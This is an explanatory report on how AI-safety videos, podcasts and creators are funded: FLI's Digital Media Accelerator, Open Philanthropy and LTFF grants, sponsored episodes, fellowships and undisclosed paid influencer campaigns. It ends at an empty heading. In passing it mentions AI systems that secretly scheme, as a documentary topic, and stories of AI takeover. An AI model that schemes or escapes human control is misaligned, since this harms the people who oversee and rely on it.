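# The FLI Digital Media Accelerator and other ways of funding AI-safety videos and podcasts

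## What the accelerator pays for and why

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI and other technologies, launched the Digital Media Accelerator in 2025. The programme gives grants to people who publish videos, podcasts, newsletters or social media posts about the risks of advanced AI. It funds individuals and small teams, and FLI prefers those who already have a following. Some other funders give multi-year grants to channels mainly about AI safety, or small grants to individuals. Others pay a popular channel for a single episode, or train creators through fellowships. These funders disagree about what their money buys, and critics ask whether payment compromises the message.

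"AI safety" broadly means the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, but the groups that pay for these videos often use it more narrowly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) described a community focused on the possibility that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, might lead to human extinction. "AI risk" is the danger itself. The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s web page for the programme, *Digital Media Accelerator*, includes under this term the consequences of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work), the difficulty of controlling such systems, systems with goals their makers did not intend, and the concentration of power in large technology companies.

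Experts dispute how likely the worst of these outcomes are. FLI writes that top AI experts agree that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that most experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims that humanity is in imminent danger. Both statements can be true, since a danger may deserve priority without being imminent. Still, a creator who accepts FLI's money is taking a side in an unresolved debate.

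### FLI and its money

Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, founded FLI in 2014 with Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark, according to the entry *Future of Life Institute* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. FLI makes grants, runs educational outreach and lobbies the United Nations, the US government and European Union institutions. Elon Musk paid for its first grant programme, which supported academic research on AI safety. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, has given FLI $1.9 million.

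FLI's largest gift by far came in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency that InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* values at $665.8 million. FLI ended up with much less. Its tax returns, which ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* collects, list losses on asset sales of $123.6 million in 2021 and $90.0 million in 2022.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, part of Buterin's gift serves as an endowment, which FLI draws on to cover the gap between its income and its spending. The endowment seems to be held outside FLI's own accounts, probably by a separate entity that pays FLI from it each year. FLI had total assets of $6.3 million at the end of 2024 but spent $46.2 million in 2025. It also declared $21.1 million in contributions for 2024, although an earlier version of *Finances* put that year's income from individual and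 new donors at only $85,000.

This makes FLI an unusual funder for creators, because it has little need to please new donors. It refuses money from governments, Big Tech and companies trying to build AGI, and it names Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI among them. FLI writes that Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions. Tallinn, another past donor, does have a role, because he sits on the five-member board, under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors. He was an early investor in Anthropic, so FLI's ban on company money does not completely separate it from the industry it criticises.

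### How creators earn a living

Most full-time creators live on a mix of advertising, sponsors, audience donations and grants. YouTube runs advertisements alongside videos and gives creators a share of the revenue, so this income rises and falls with views. A sponsor pays for a mention or a whole episode. Viewers and readers may donate or buy subscriptions. Grants are the least common of the four and usually come from foundations with a cause to promote.

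Advertising can bring in very little for a show about AI risk. Doom Debates, which hosts debates about whether AI will cause human extinction, reported its income in a Manifund funding appeal, *Humanity's forum for high-quality discourse about AI extinction risk*. The show earned about $5,000 a year from YouTube advertising and about the same from Substack newsletter subscriptions. Its only other funding was viewer donations, which totalled more than $250,000. A creator without similar donations could not live on the remaining $10,000 a year.

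The owner of a general channel with millions of subscribers can already make a living, but a video about AI risk takes the place of one on a subject the audience is known to like. A grant can make up for the lost income or pay for the extra research. The accelerator is open to these creators as well as to those who can't yet make a living from their work.

### The terms

FLI wants creators who already have a following and are interested in raising awareness of AI risk. It looks for ideas that would bring the subject to new audiences. It is "especially eager" to support people who would make AI safety a regular part of their output rather than produce a single piece. FLI states these as preferences, and it publishes no minimum audience size and does not formally exclude newcomers.

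FLI gives six examples of what it might fund:

- a series of explanatory YouTube videos about AI safety
- a channel, on TikTok for instance, that covers AI news every day
- a newsletter that explains new research papers on AI safety
- a short series about the effects of AGI on work, on an existing account with another focus, such as education
- more coverage of AI risk on an existing channel about technology news
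- a podcast series for general listeners about progress towards AGI and what it would mean

Of the examples, only the education account and the technology channel involve established creators adding AI to the subjects they already cover. The daily news channel and the research newsletter would be dedicated to AI from the start. So the accelerator can fund dedicated channels too, and FLI prefers creators with a following but doesn't require one.

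The application form takes about half an hour to fill in. In an early version of *Digital Media Accelerator*, from April 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) said that it took applications on a rolling basis and received too many to give everyone detailed feedback. Ogar's *Future of Life Institute Digital Media Accelerator 2026*, a listing from July 2026, still described the deadline as rolling.

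Between April 2025 and December 2026, FLI left its opening argument, preferences and six examples unchanged. It dropped the sentences about rolling applications and limited feedback, and added a portal where applicants can track their applications. It also made two other additions that affect what audiences see.

One is that creators who receive a grant must now disclose FLI's support "in a manner appropriate for their platform." That wording leaves the details to the creator. A spoken acknowledgement at the start of a video might satisfy it, and so might a line in the description that few viewers open. FLI does not specify whether the notice must appear on every piece that a grant helped to pay for. It is also unclear when the rule began. FLI did not mention it publicly in April 2025, but may have included it in grant agreements from the beginning. Ogar's listing copied most of FLI's text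 in July 2026 but did not include the rule. This hints that the rule came later, but only weakly, because the listing also omits the contact line next to the rule.

The other addition is a list of priorities, which FLI published in September 2026. FLI now favours content about the AI industry's "race-to-replace" and how to change course towards a "pro-human path"; emerging risks, growing harms and worrying incidents involving advanced AI; and how people might lose control of such systems. At the same time, FLI warned that reviews were taking longer than normal, but gave no reason.

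As written, these priorities narrow the programme. The original examples included neutral-sounding work such as daily news and research summaries, whereas a video about the "race-to-replace" starts from FLI's own account of what the industry is doing, and the "pro-human path" is FLI's name for the remedy. A creator could cover the topic and disagree with FLI. FLI has published no selection criteria beyond these preferences and no sample of its decisions, so it is unclear whether it would fund such a video.

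### Scale and recipients

Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the accelerator had funded 30 projects by April 2026. The newspaper also found that FLI planned in its application form to spend $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year. FLI has not published what it actually spent. If it had kept to the plan for the twelve months before Cumming spoke, the average project would have received $40,000, but the true average could be well above or below that.

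The accelerator is a modest programme for FLI. A full year at the planned rate would equal about a fifth of FLI's 2025 media and outreach spending and less than 3% of its total spending. FLI's audited accounts for 2025 record $5.8 million for media and outreach, about three times the previous year's amount, and $26.7 million in grants to charitable organisations. FLI does not say which of these categories includes the accelerator, but media and outreach seems likelier because most creators are not charities.

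FLI has published no list of the accelerator's grants, no amounts for individual creators and no results. It has been more open about other programmes. In the summer of 2024, its newsletter *New $4 million grants program!* announced that FLI had given $15,000 each to 16 projects, on the use of AI for global problems and on institutions to govern AGI, and linked to descriptions of all of them.

That leaves creators' own disclosures and remarks by people in the field. The clearest lead is Siliconversations, a YouTube channel about AI safety. Chana Messinger, who works on the video programme of the careers charity 80,000 Hours and keeps a list of people who make such videos, noted in *What's going on in video in AI Safety these days?* (2025) that the channel "has received funding" from FLI, but did not name the programme. The accelerator had been open for several months by then, so it is a plausible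 source, but FLI has also worked with creators in other ways. In 2024, before the accelerator existed, it helped the YouTube channel Pindex produce a video about AI risk with the actor Stephen Fry.

The Frame Fellowship is an eight-week training programme for creators in Berkeley, California. After its first round, 60% of the fellows received money, contracts or partnerships from FLI, the campaign group ControlAI and other organisations, according to *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*. The Philadelphia Inquirer counted about a dozen fellows, so 60% is perhaps seven people. FLI may have supported several of them or only one.

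The disclosure rule could eventually fill some of this gap, since viewers could use the notices to compile a list of funded creators. But unless FLI publishes its own list, outsiders can't tell a creator who took no money from one who took it and didn't disclose it.

### FLI's other media spending

FLI has several other projects that produce or fund AI content for the public, and they are easy to confuse with the accelerator. It makes its own weekly podcast, hosted by Gus Docker. It also runs contests, which reward finished work, while accelerator grants support future work. The 2024 Superintelligence Imagined contest offered five prizes of $10,000 for creative material on the risks of superintelligence. Suzy Shepherd's 27-minute film *Writing Doom* won the grand prize, reportedly $20,000. A later contest offered more than $100,000 in prizes for digital media based on *Keep the Future Human*,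 an essay by FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre. Messinger lists the TikTok creator PhilosopherGames among that contest's winners.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) began Protect What's Human, a separate campaign for AI regulation, with advertisements across the United States. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is making us anxious about AI", 2026), a critical Chinese article, puts FLI's advertising at $8 million, more than six times the accelerator's planned annual budget. Huxiu also reports that a public relations firm, People First, has recruited creators for the campaign, including teachers, builders, parents and veterans. If so, some creators whose posts FLI funds may never have applied to the accelerator.

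### FLI's case for paying creators

FLI argues that people could still steer AI towards what it calls "Tool AI", controllable systems that help people instead of replacing them, but that public awareness and understanding remain limited. Past spending gives this argument some support. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that, for about a decade, wealthy donors put hundreds of millions of dollars into persuading elite institutions to take the danger seriously. The wider public heard much less about it. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, found that people rank existential risk last among their possible worries about AI, behind job losses and the effect on human relationships. That may reflect limited awareness, but people may also have heard the warnings and found them unconvincing.

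An advocacy group that starts a channel has almost no viewers at first, while an established creator has spent years building an audience that trusts them. ControlAI's experience suggests how large the difference can be. All the videos on its own channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a creator drew 1.6 million. Creators also know how to speak to their viewers. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who now runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, told the Frame fellows that specialist terms such as "recursive self-improvement" mean nothing to most people, and someone who explains science or technology for a living has already learned to do without them.

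FLI's preference for continuing coverage follows from the same reasoning. People who look for a channel about AI safety are probably already interested in it, while the followers of a teacher or a technology reviewer will hear about it only if that person brings it up. Janet Oganah, a Frame fellow who posts on TikTok as JatGPT, mostly discusses AI through jobs and working life. About 70% of her audience are women, and many of her followers belong to the African diaspora or live in East Africa. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that they might not otherwise hear from the AI safety community.

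Regular coverage also matters because viewers can skip a single video and news about AI dates quickly. A creator who returns to the subject every few weeks can correct earlier mistakes and follow events as they happen. The creator also has time to learn the field, which a single commission rarely allows. These benefits depend on creators continuing their coverage after the grant ends, and FLI has not reported how many of its first 30 projects have done so.

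## Grants to channels devoted to AI safety

Other funders prefer to build channels mainly about AI safety and support them for years. This gives presenters who cover nothing else time to understand a difficult field, check explanations with researchers and build on earlier videos. A science presenter with a grant for a few AI videos has to learn the subject alongside other work. The specialist channel's audience may be smaller, but it is more likely to include students and programmers who could work on AI safety.

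People rarely change career after one video. *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers*, an analysis from 2025, gives its lead author's impression that it often takes one to three years of contact with the ideas of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. If that is roughly right, a dedicated channel has an advantage, because it can keep supplying an interested viewer with videos for that long. But a reader who commented on the analysis argued that people who watch a half-hour video on AI safety already accept the idea. A dedicated channel therefore needs some way to reach newcomers. Robert Miles, who runs the best-known one, found many of his new viewers through someone else's channel.

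### Open Philanthropy and Rational Animations

Rational Animations is a YouTube channel that makes animated explainers. Open Philanthropy first funded it in November 2021 with two grants totalling $285,000, made through a call for outreach projects that would grow the community of people working to reduce global catastrophic risks. It gave the channel another $1,000,000 in May 2023 and announced a larger, two-year grant in February 2024.

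The stated purpose of the grants was always to pay for animating videos about AI and AI risk, as well as rationality, effective altruism and transformative technology. Open Philanthropy has not said that the channel must make a set number of videos about AI.

Open Philanthropy made the 2023 and 2024 grants through a programme (later renamed Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building) for "growing and empowering" the community that works on catastrophic risk. So it treated the videos mainly as a way to recruit people. Recruitment doesn't require the very large audience needed to change public opinion, because it can succeed if a small share of viewers go on to study the problem or work on it.

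Open Philanthropy first gave the size of the 2024 grant as €2,740,000 (about $2.98 million), but *Rational Animations — Video Animation Costs (2024)* (Good Ventures, 2024) now lists it as €1,370,000 (about $1.5 million). Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, notes that the amount changed in January 2025 but gives no reason.

In euros, the new amount is exactly half the old one, and the change came eleven months into a two-year grant. A second instalment may have been cancelled, or another donor may have taken over part of the cost. Open Philanthropy's grants to the channel now total about $2.8 million, and the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, gave $400,000. *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers* puts the channel's total grants at about $4.4 million, based on what Rational Animations reported, which leaves about $1.2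 million from other sources.

A cut like this would matter more to an animation studio than to a person with a camera, because a studio has a team to pay. Open Philanthropy has also ended its support for one studio, Should We Studio, altogether. It awarded the studio $2.32 million over two years for animated videos. It described a 2023 grant to the studio as an "exit grant", according to Longterm Wiki's *Should We Studio — Video Production (2023)*. A funder that intends to support a channel for a long time can therefore still reconsider at each renewal, and perhaps sooner.

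Dedicated channels can still apply to the same grantmaker, now called Coefficient Giving. Its open call, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, partly replaces the one from 2021 and covers documentaries, YouTube videos and podcasts. Grants range from small ones for individuals to multi-year ones for organisations. Coefficient Giving expects to make most decisions within three months.

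### The Long-Term Future Fund and Robert Miles

Robert Miles has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. He paid for his early work himself and began asking for grants around 2018. His main known funder was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a donor-supported fund within EA Funds that made mostly small grants to individuals and projects. Its managers focused on small grants partly because Open Philanthropy made few of them.

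EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) lists a $39,000 grant to Miles for videos on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The LTFF gave him $60,000 in 2020, $82,000 in 2022 and $121,575 in 2023. The four grants total $302,575, close to the $300,000 or so that *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers* cites from the Donations List Website, a public record of charitable giving. Miles had thought the total was higher. He commented, "Apparently I am not good at asking for money," and added that he should have been spending more.

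Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, wrote in EA Funds' *September 2020* (2020) that the 2020 grant was mostly a renewal, and he repeated his reasons for an earlier grant. Miles was the only video maker among the round's 12 recipients and received about 15% of the money. The grant also covered help with communications for AI safety organisations.

Habryka's main reason was the way Miles presented the subject. Miles treated alignment as a technical problem, mostly in computer science, so a technical audience could see it as part of their own profession. He kept it out of politics and did not divide researchers into good and bad ones. According to Habryka, Miles wanted to interest future researchers and put good explanations ahead of getting more views. Miles also asked people at the AI company DeepMind and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies alignment,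 which concepts needed explaining better.

Habryka judged Miles's reach partly by his guest appearances on Computerphile, a popular YouTube channel about computing. At the time of the earlier grant, videos on Miles's own channel averaged about 20,000 views, while his Computerphile videos often passed 100,000, even on abstract topics such as corrigibility (roughly, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off). By 2020 the videos on his own channel usually passed 100,000 views too. Habryka wrote that it would not surprise him if more than 15% of the people who had discovered AI alignment in the previous year had done so through Miles's channel. This was a guess, and he admitted that he did not know how much engagement the views represented.

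Miles is a less clear-cut example of the rival approach because Computerphile, an established general channel, supplied many of his viewers. He later estimated that people have spent about twice as long watching his Computerphile videos as watching his own channel. The LTFF paid for his expertise, so his success supports the case for specialists, but it also supports FLI's belief that it helps to start with an existing audience.

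There is some evidence that the recruiting worked. For *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers*, the lead author asked about 50 people to name AI safety creators, and all of them mentioned Miles first. Three said they worked in the field because of his videos. Most of the 50 were people the lead author met at a venue and a social event in San Francisco, where interest in AI safety is unusually common. Michael Trazzi, who also makes videos about AI safety, objected that people think of Miles first largely because he started first. That is a fair objection to the ranking, but it doesn't account for the three people who credited Miles's videos for their careers, which is the kind of result Habryka hoped for.

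Habryka also said the grant could do harm if it made the field grow too quickly. Coordination might become harder, bad ideas might spread, and too many people might join without the background to contribute. He thought there was at least a 5% chance that growth was bad for the field at that point, but he trusted Miles to think about this and act appropriately if growth did turn out to be bad.

### What replaced the LTFF

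The LTFF continued to make occasional media grants, including $27,000 to David Williams-King in 2024. EA Funds closed it in August 2026. Caleb Parikh, who had led the fund, explained why in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. The managers had other work they considered more valuable, and some of the grants that most excited Parikh carried legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses EA Funds. He mentioned grants to individuals and for-profit businesses, categories that include most creators.

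Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, is open to individuals and to new projects at existing organisations. Grants typically range from $10,000 to $150,000, which would cover every grant the LTFF made to Miles. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists field-building and advocacy among the work the fund supports but does not mention media. A video project could qualify under either heading, but the applicant would have to argue that it fits. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (Lundin, 2026) promised a first report on the fund's grants before the end of 2026, which may show whether any went to creators.

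The fund started with only about $1 million. Up to three-quarters of the LTFF's remaining money will instead go mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaking system that Habryka started. Evaluators rank the projects, and each donor decides which evaluators to follow. The first round is expected to give away $15 million to $25 million, and its donors include Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who sits on FLI's board. Individuals can apply, so the people who used to fund small media projects may continue to do so through Lightcone Commons.

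### Channels run by staff or supported by their own income

A nonprofit can also make a channel itself. Staff at 80,000 Hours produce AI in Context, so the people who write and present it draw salaries and don't have to find a grant for each video. *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers* cites Aric Floyd, the presenter, as saying that the first full-length video cost about $126,000, of which about $75,000 was for staff time and the rest for production.

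Few newcomers could risk that much on a first attempt. The team was still mainly finding out whether it could make good videos and had not yet concentrated on reaching a particular audience. An organisation with a budget can afford such an experiment and try again if the first video fails. But 80,000 Hours also encourages people to pursue careers in AI safety, so the charity that pays for the videos and decides what they cover has an interest in how viewers respond.

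Some channels can earn much of what they cost. The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast about AI hosted by Nathan Labenz, earns money from sponsors and YouTube advertising. Over about two years it spent roughly $500,000, half on production and half on Labenz's pay, and earned about the same amount. The analysis uses a cost of $750,000 because it values his time at twice what he was paid. By that estimate, the podcast roughly broke even partly because Labenz accepted less than his work was worth.

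Drew Spartz runs Species, a YouTube channel about the dangers of AI. He estimated that he had spent $100,000 on its videos, plus a year of his own time, which he valued at another $100,000. In his comments on the analysis, he reported earning about $4 in advertising per thousand views on his shortest video (ten minutes) and about $7 on his longest (40 minutes). At those rates, the channel would need 29 to 50 million views to earn back the $200,000.

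Sponsors pay far more. Spartz estimated that a sponsorship on a video with a million views is worth $30,000 to $70,000, although he stressed that the range was uncertain. At those rates, three to seven such videos would bring in $200,000. He wrote that views of short videos earn 10 to 100 times less, from both advertising and sponsors. A channel that depends on this income therefore has a strong reason to make long videos and to get as many clicks as possible.

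Spartz, for example, says that one of his videos took off after "murder" replaced "blackmail" in its title. Changing the title didn't change the video, and "murder" may have described it just as accurately. Videos sometimes take off late for other reasons, so this one case doesn't prove that the word was responsible. But a creator who sees views jump after such a change has good reason to choose the more alarming word next time, and may eventually choose subjects that suit such words.

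Grants reduce this pressure to chase views because the money arrives before anyone has watched the video, but a creator who expects to apply again next year will still track view counts. Habryka praised Miles for not chasing views, yet he also cited the fivefold rise in Miles's views when renewing the grant.

### How they compare with a creator grant

Miles and Rational Animations own their channels, as recipients of accelerator grants do, and would keep their subscribers if a funder left. Many of those subscribers came for AI safety, so another funder could take over and still reach them. A technology reviewer with an accelerator grant could go back to reviewing phones when the money runs out and would probably lose very few followers. 80,000 Hours owns AI in Context, so it could replace the presenter and continue the channel.

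How long the support lasts depends on the funder. Open Philanthropy's 2024 grant to Rational Animations was meant to last two years, while the LTFF decided on each of Miles's grants separately. 80,000 Hours can pay for AI in Context for as long as it wants a video programme, and The Cognitive Revolution can continue as long as it has sponsors. FLI has not said how long an accelerator grant lasts. If the average grant is near the $40,000 that FLI's planned budget implies, it is about what Miles remembers receiving for a year's work in 2018, and could support one frugal person but not an animation studio.

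Open Philanthropy's stated purpose leaves Rational Animations a wide choice of topics, some of which have little to do with AI. Miles chose his own topics, with advice from researchers. FLI requests more specific content in its list of priorities, based on its own view of the industry. Coefficient Giving also has preferences, but one of its examples is a documentary series on AI systems that secretly scheme, with "thoughtful cases for and against this possibility." FLI doesn't make a similar request for the opposing case in its priorities. A channel that relies on advertising and sponsorship doesn't need a grantmaker's approval, but it can't keep covering a topic that draws few viewers.

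The LTFF was the most open about its reasons, though it became less so. It stopped requiring grantees to accept a public report, and its former chair defended the change in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, saying it brought in better opportunities. According to *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), 52 grantees asked the fund not to report on their grants. Those grants came to $1.41 million of the $12.16 million the fund had paid out, so the public could still see where most of the money went.

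Open Philanthropy lists the amount, purpose and programme for each grant to Rational Animations, but it doesn't explain why it chose the channel or why it halved the 2024 grant. Anyone can compare what Habryka expected of Miles in his 2020 report with what happened. Outsiders can't check accelerator grants this way because FLI publishes neither names nor amounts.

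## Paying established channels, and the dispute over paid messages

FLI is one of several organisations that pay creators who already have an audience. Some of the others commission specific videos instead of giving grants. They agree with the creator in advance on what a video will cover, and may review it before it is published. This gives the organisation more control over the message, but viewers have more reason to wonder whose opinion they are hearing.

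### Buying a place on a popular channel

An early example is Open Philanthropy's contract with Kurzgesagt, a YouTube channel and design studio that makes educational videos on many subjects. Open Philanthropy's *Kurzgesagt* values the contract at €2,413,800 (about $2.65 million) over two years, almost as much as Open Philanthropy's grants to Rational Animations combined. The money was for videos on topics relevant to effective altruism and humanity's long-run future. Kurzgesagt also intended to translate existing videos into other languages. Open Philanthropy did not specify how many new videos it would get or whether any had to be about AI.

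The deal was a contractor agreement, which Open Philanthropy does not usually publish. A contractor normally has to deliver something specific, while a grantee has more freedom, so it matters who had the final say over the videos. Open Philanthropy's description doesn't cover editorial control, including whether the funder chose subjects, read scripts or could ask for changes. Kurzgesagt's staff reviewed the description before it went online, so both sides could have addressed this.

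More detail is available about a much smaller deal, an advertisement that 80,000 Hours placed in a video by the YouTuber Tom Scott. In *nice 1min 80 000 hours ad on youtube video*, a discussion on the EA Forum, the person who negotiated the deal described encouraging creators to use their own tone and judgement, partly because more viewers respond to such advertisements, but also signing off on Scott's script and the final film. Approving a short advertisement leaves the rest of the video alone, but if an organisation sponsored a whole episode about its own cause, the same approval would extend to the science.

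ControlAI is a British nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. Its *Superintelligent AI* sets out that position. ControlAI sponsors whole episodes. One collaboration drew 1.6 million views, compared with about 8,000 for everything on ControlAI's own channel. It also sponsored an episode of SciShow, Hank Green's science channel, that drew 1.8 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Some of ControlAI's partners also ask viewers to email their legislators.

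SciShow's regular viewers would probably also have watched an episode on another subject, so ControlAI mainly paid to change what a large existing audience saw that day. This makes sense for a campaign group, but it is also what critics of paid messages object to.

AI safety groups tend to approach science educators and people who already post about AI. They have approached the hosts of Veritasium, which has more than 20 million subscribers, and Catherine Goetze, who gives tips on TikTok about using AI. Some of the videos explain how researchers measure AI progress, or describe existing systems that behaved in unexpected ways, rather than dwelling on extinction.

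*Playing Googles Game* reports interviews with 12 popular educational YouTubers, who wanted to share their work freely but needed to support themselves. Such creators may find a sponsor who wants a serious video about AI more appealing than one who wants an ad for a consumer product.

### Training creators, or advising them for free

The Frame Fellowship gives creators training, money, studio space and introductions. Its first round ran from January to March 2026, with 11 fellows chosen from more than 150 applicants. During those eight weeks, 60% of what they published had to be about AI's impact on society. The rule didn't require a particular conclusion, so a fellow could satisfy it with videos about automation at work or with a video arguing that fears of extinction are exaggerated.

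The organisers reported more than 260 pieces of content and an estimated 7 million views, or about 27,000 views per piece. Many fellows also increased their reach or audience, some twelvefold. Fellows included TikTok creators and YouTubers, so the total combines views of short clips and much longer videos.

Training can influence what creators think even if nobody writes their scripts. The fellows' mentors included Robert Miles, Drew Spartz of Species and the teams behind AI in Context and Doom Debates, all of whom take AI risk seriously. Spartz has moved towards fictional or speculative stories about AI takeovers because, he said, disaster stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion." Creators who spend two months with these mentors may well come to share their views, and may be sincere when they repeat them.

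The second round was due to run for ten weeks, from 7 September to 15 November 2026, with 14 creators. Six were to work with particular organisations, including the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, and The Midas Project, a watchdog that investigates AI companies. The organisers had advertised these placements to AI safety groups as a way to "amplify your messages." A fellow placed this way is closer to a communications officer than an independent creator, although the work may appear on similar feeds.

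CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, gives free advice to French YouTubers who cover the subject, but doesn't pay them. They can therefore accept a correction and ignore a suggestion without worrying about a fee. CeSIA's own views may still affect the advice, which can help only people who already want to make a video and does little for those who can't spare the time.

### The charge that payment buys opinions

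On 5 September 2026 Sabine Hossenfelder, a German theoretical physicist who makes science videos, published a video about offers of money to say that AI will kill us. According to Huxiu, she said that people pay for two opposite stories about AI, doom and optimism. They prepare scripts and arguments in advance, and most of the deals remain secret. An offer to Hossenfelder came with a finished script that specified which papers to cite, which warnings to repeat and how frightened to look. She had little room to change the script, and she turned the offer down.

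Accounts of the video differ on who approached her. Huxiu describes a lobbying organisation that would not reveal who funded it, whereas a summary on the website Podwise attributes the offers to CAIS and ControlAI. Both could be right if she described several offers. Huxiu doesn't connect FLI with the offer, although its article discusses FLI's advertising campaign straight afterwards.

A creator can tell viewers that ControlAI paid for a video, but can't name a funder whose identity an agency keeps secret. Hossenfelder's account of her own experience is good evidence that someone makes scripted offers, but much weaker evidence that most paid videos about AI risk follow a script or that most creators hide the payment.

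A job that CAIS advertised in June 2026 also confirms that it seeks out creators. The social media and community manager, paid $120,000 to $160,000 a year, would contact creators and people who cut long videos into clips. CAIS described this work in the advertisement as "build the amplifier network," according to Huxiu. This is fairly ordinary public relations, and it doesn't mean that CAIS tells creators what to say.

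FLI's Protect What's Human campaign, as Huxiu describes it, is closer to what Hossenfelder complained about. Creators take an assignment, write to a common framework, revise, publish and receive a fee 10 to 15 working days later, however few followers they have. If Huxiu is right, FLI funds both projects that creators propose themselves, through the accelerator, and posts made to assignment, through the campaign. A viewer who learns only that FLI paid for a post can't tell which arrangement produced it.

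### The industry's influencers

The AI industry's allies also pay creators, and the evidence of secrecy is stronger in their case. Build American AI is a nonprofit offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums). The nonprofit wants the federal government, not the states, to regulate AI. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that the nonprofit planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising in its first months and does not have to disclose its donors because of its nonprofit status.

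Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread Build American AI's message. She learned of the campaign when one agency, SM4, invited her to take part. According to the extracts in The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), the agency wanted posts on why the United States must beat China. One sample script ended with "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!"

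Two influencers who post about family life labelled their posts as advertisements but did not mention that a group lobbying over AI regulation had paid for them. A mother's claim on Instagram that AI helps her stay organised sounds quite different to viewers who know that such a group paid for it.

The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against the big technology companies, and its headline simplifies where the money comes from. Huxiu lists the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among the donors and early backers of the super PAC Leading the Future, along with two individuals, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and a co-founder of Palantir, Joe Lonsdale. OpenAI told WIRED that it had no organisational relationship with the super PAC and had given it no company money.

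A later investigation, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, suggests that such payments are common. It found that more than 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to promote articles, most of which favoured the AI industry. The likely organiser was Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators for each click, sign-up or other response. Most of the posts gave no sign of sponsorship. One was labelled an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI.

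The investigator, Philip Dowdell, inferred the payments from tracking links, and Urban Legend declined to comment. Model Republic has ties to The Midas Project, so this evidence comes from the industry's opponents. But Dowdell also reported that three of at least two dozen AI campaigns promoted articles that took a cautious or pro-safety view. He did not establish who paid for those three, so the industry's allies may not be the only ones using the network.

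Many creators seem willing to take political money without disclosing it. NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) reports an undercover test in which 35% of TikTok influencers agreed to promote candidates in the US midterm elections without disclosing payment. The test did not cover messages about AI, but a group with such a message would be dealing with the same kind of creators.

### How sponsors and creators reply

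Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and chief executive, defends sponsorship by citing a "massive awareness gap with the public." He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that people, himself included, get much of their information from creators. A campaign group that believes a danger is urgent and that few people understand it could lose years waiting for popular channels to take an interest on their own. Waiting would also leave paid videos to groups such as Build American AI.

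Miotti's argument justifies trying to reach people through creators, but it doesn't settle how much control the sponsor should have over what they say. ControlAI could pay for an episode on superintelligence and let the host reach their own conclusion, but the host might then tell 1.8 million people not to worry.

In reply, Hank Green told the newspaper that he wants to expose viewers to a variety of opinions on AI, and he pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel. His guests included Senator Bernie Sanders, critics of AI companies' hype, and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Green leans towards thinking that "it's silly to think AI would kill us," though he added that he is very optimistic by nature.

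So at least one well-known creator took ControlAI's money without adopting its opinion. But Green's interviews were on a different channel from the sponsored episode, so SciShow viewers may never see them. He also has other income, so he risks less by disagreeing with a sponsor in a national newspaper than a fellow would if they had just left Frame and were looking for a first contract.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety practices, sees "a real risk" that many people in AI safety are too close to AI companies and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them. Moskovitz, like Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. Kokotajlo was speaking about the movement as a whole, not creators, but if he is right, money from the movement could make a video too gentle on the companies, even while it exaggerates what their products might do.

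Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told the newspaper that money going to the opposing camps has polarised the field. She argued that policymakers now treat AI safety as something either to embrace or to resist, while AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. Naming every sponsor would not resolve her complaint, which is about the subjects that lack a wealthy backer.

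### What disclosure leaves out

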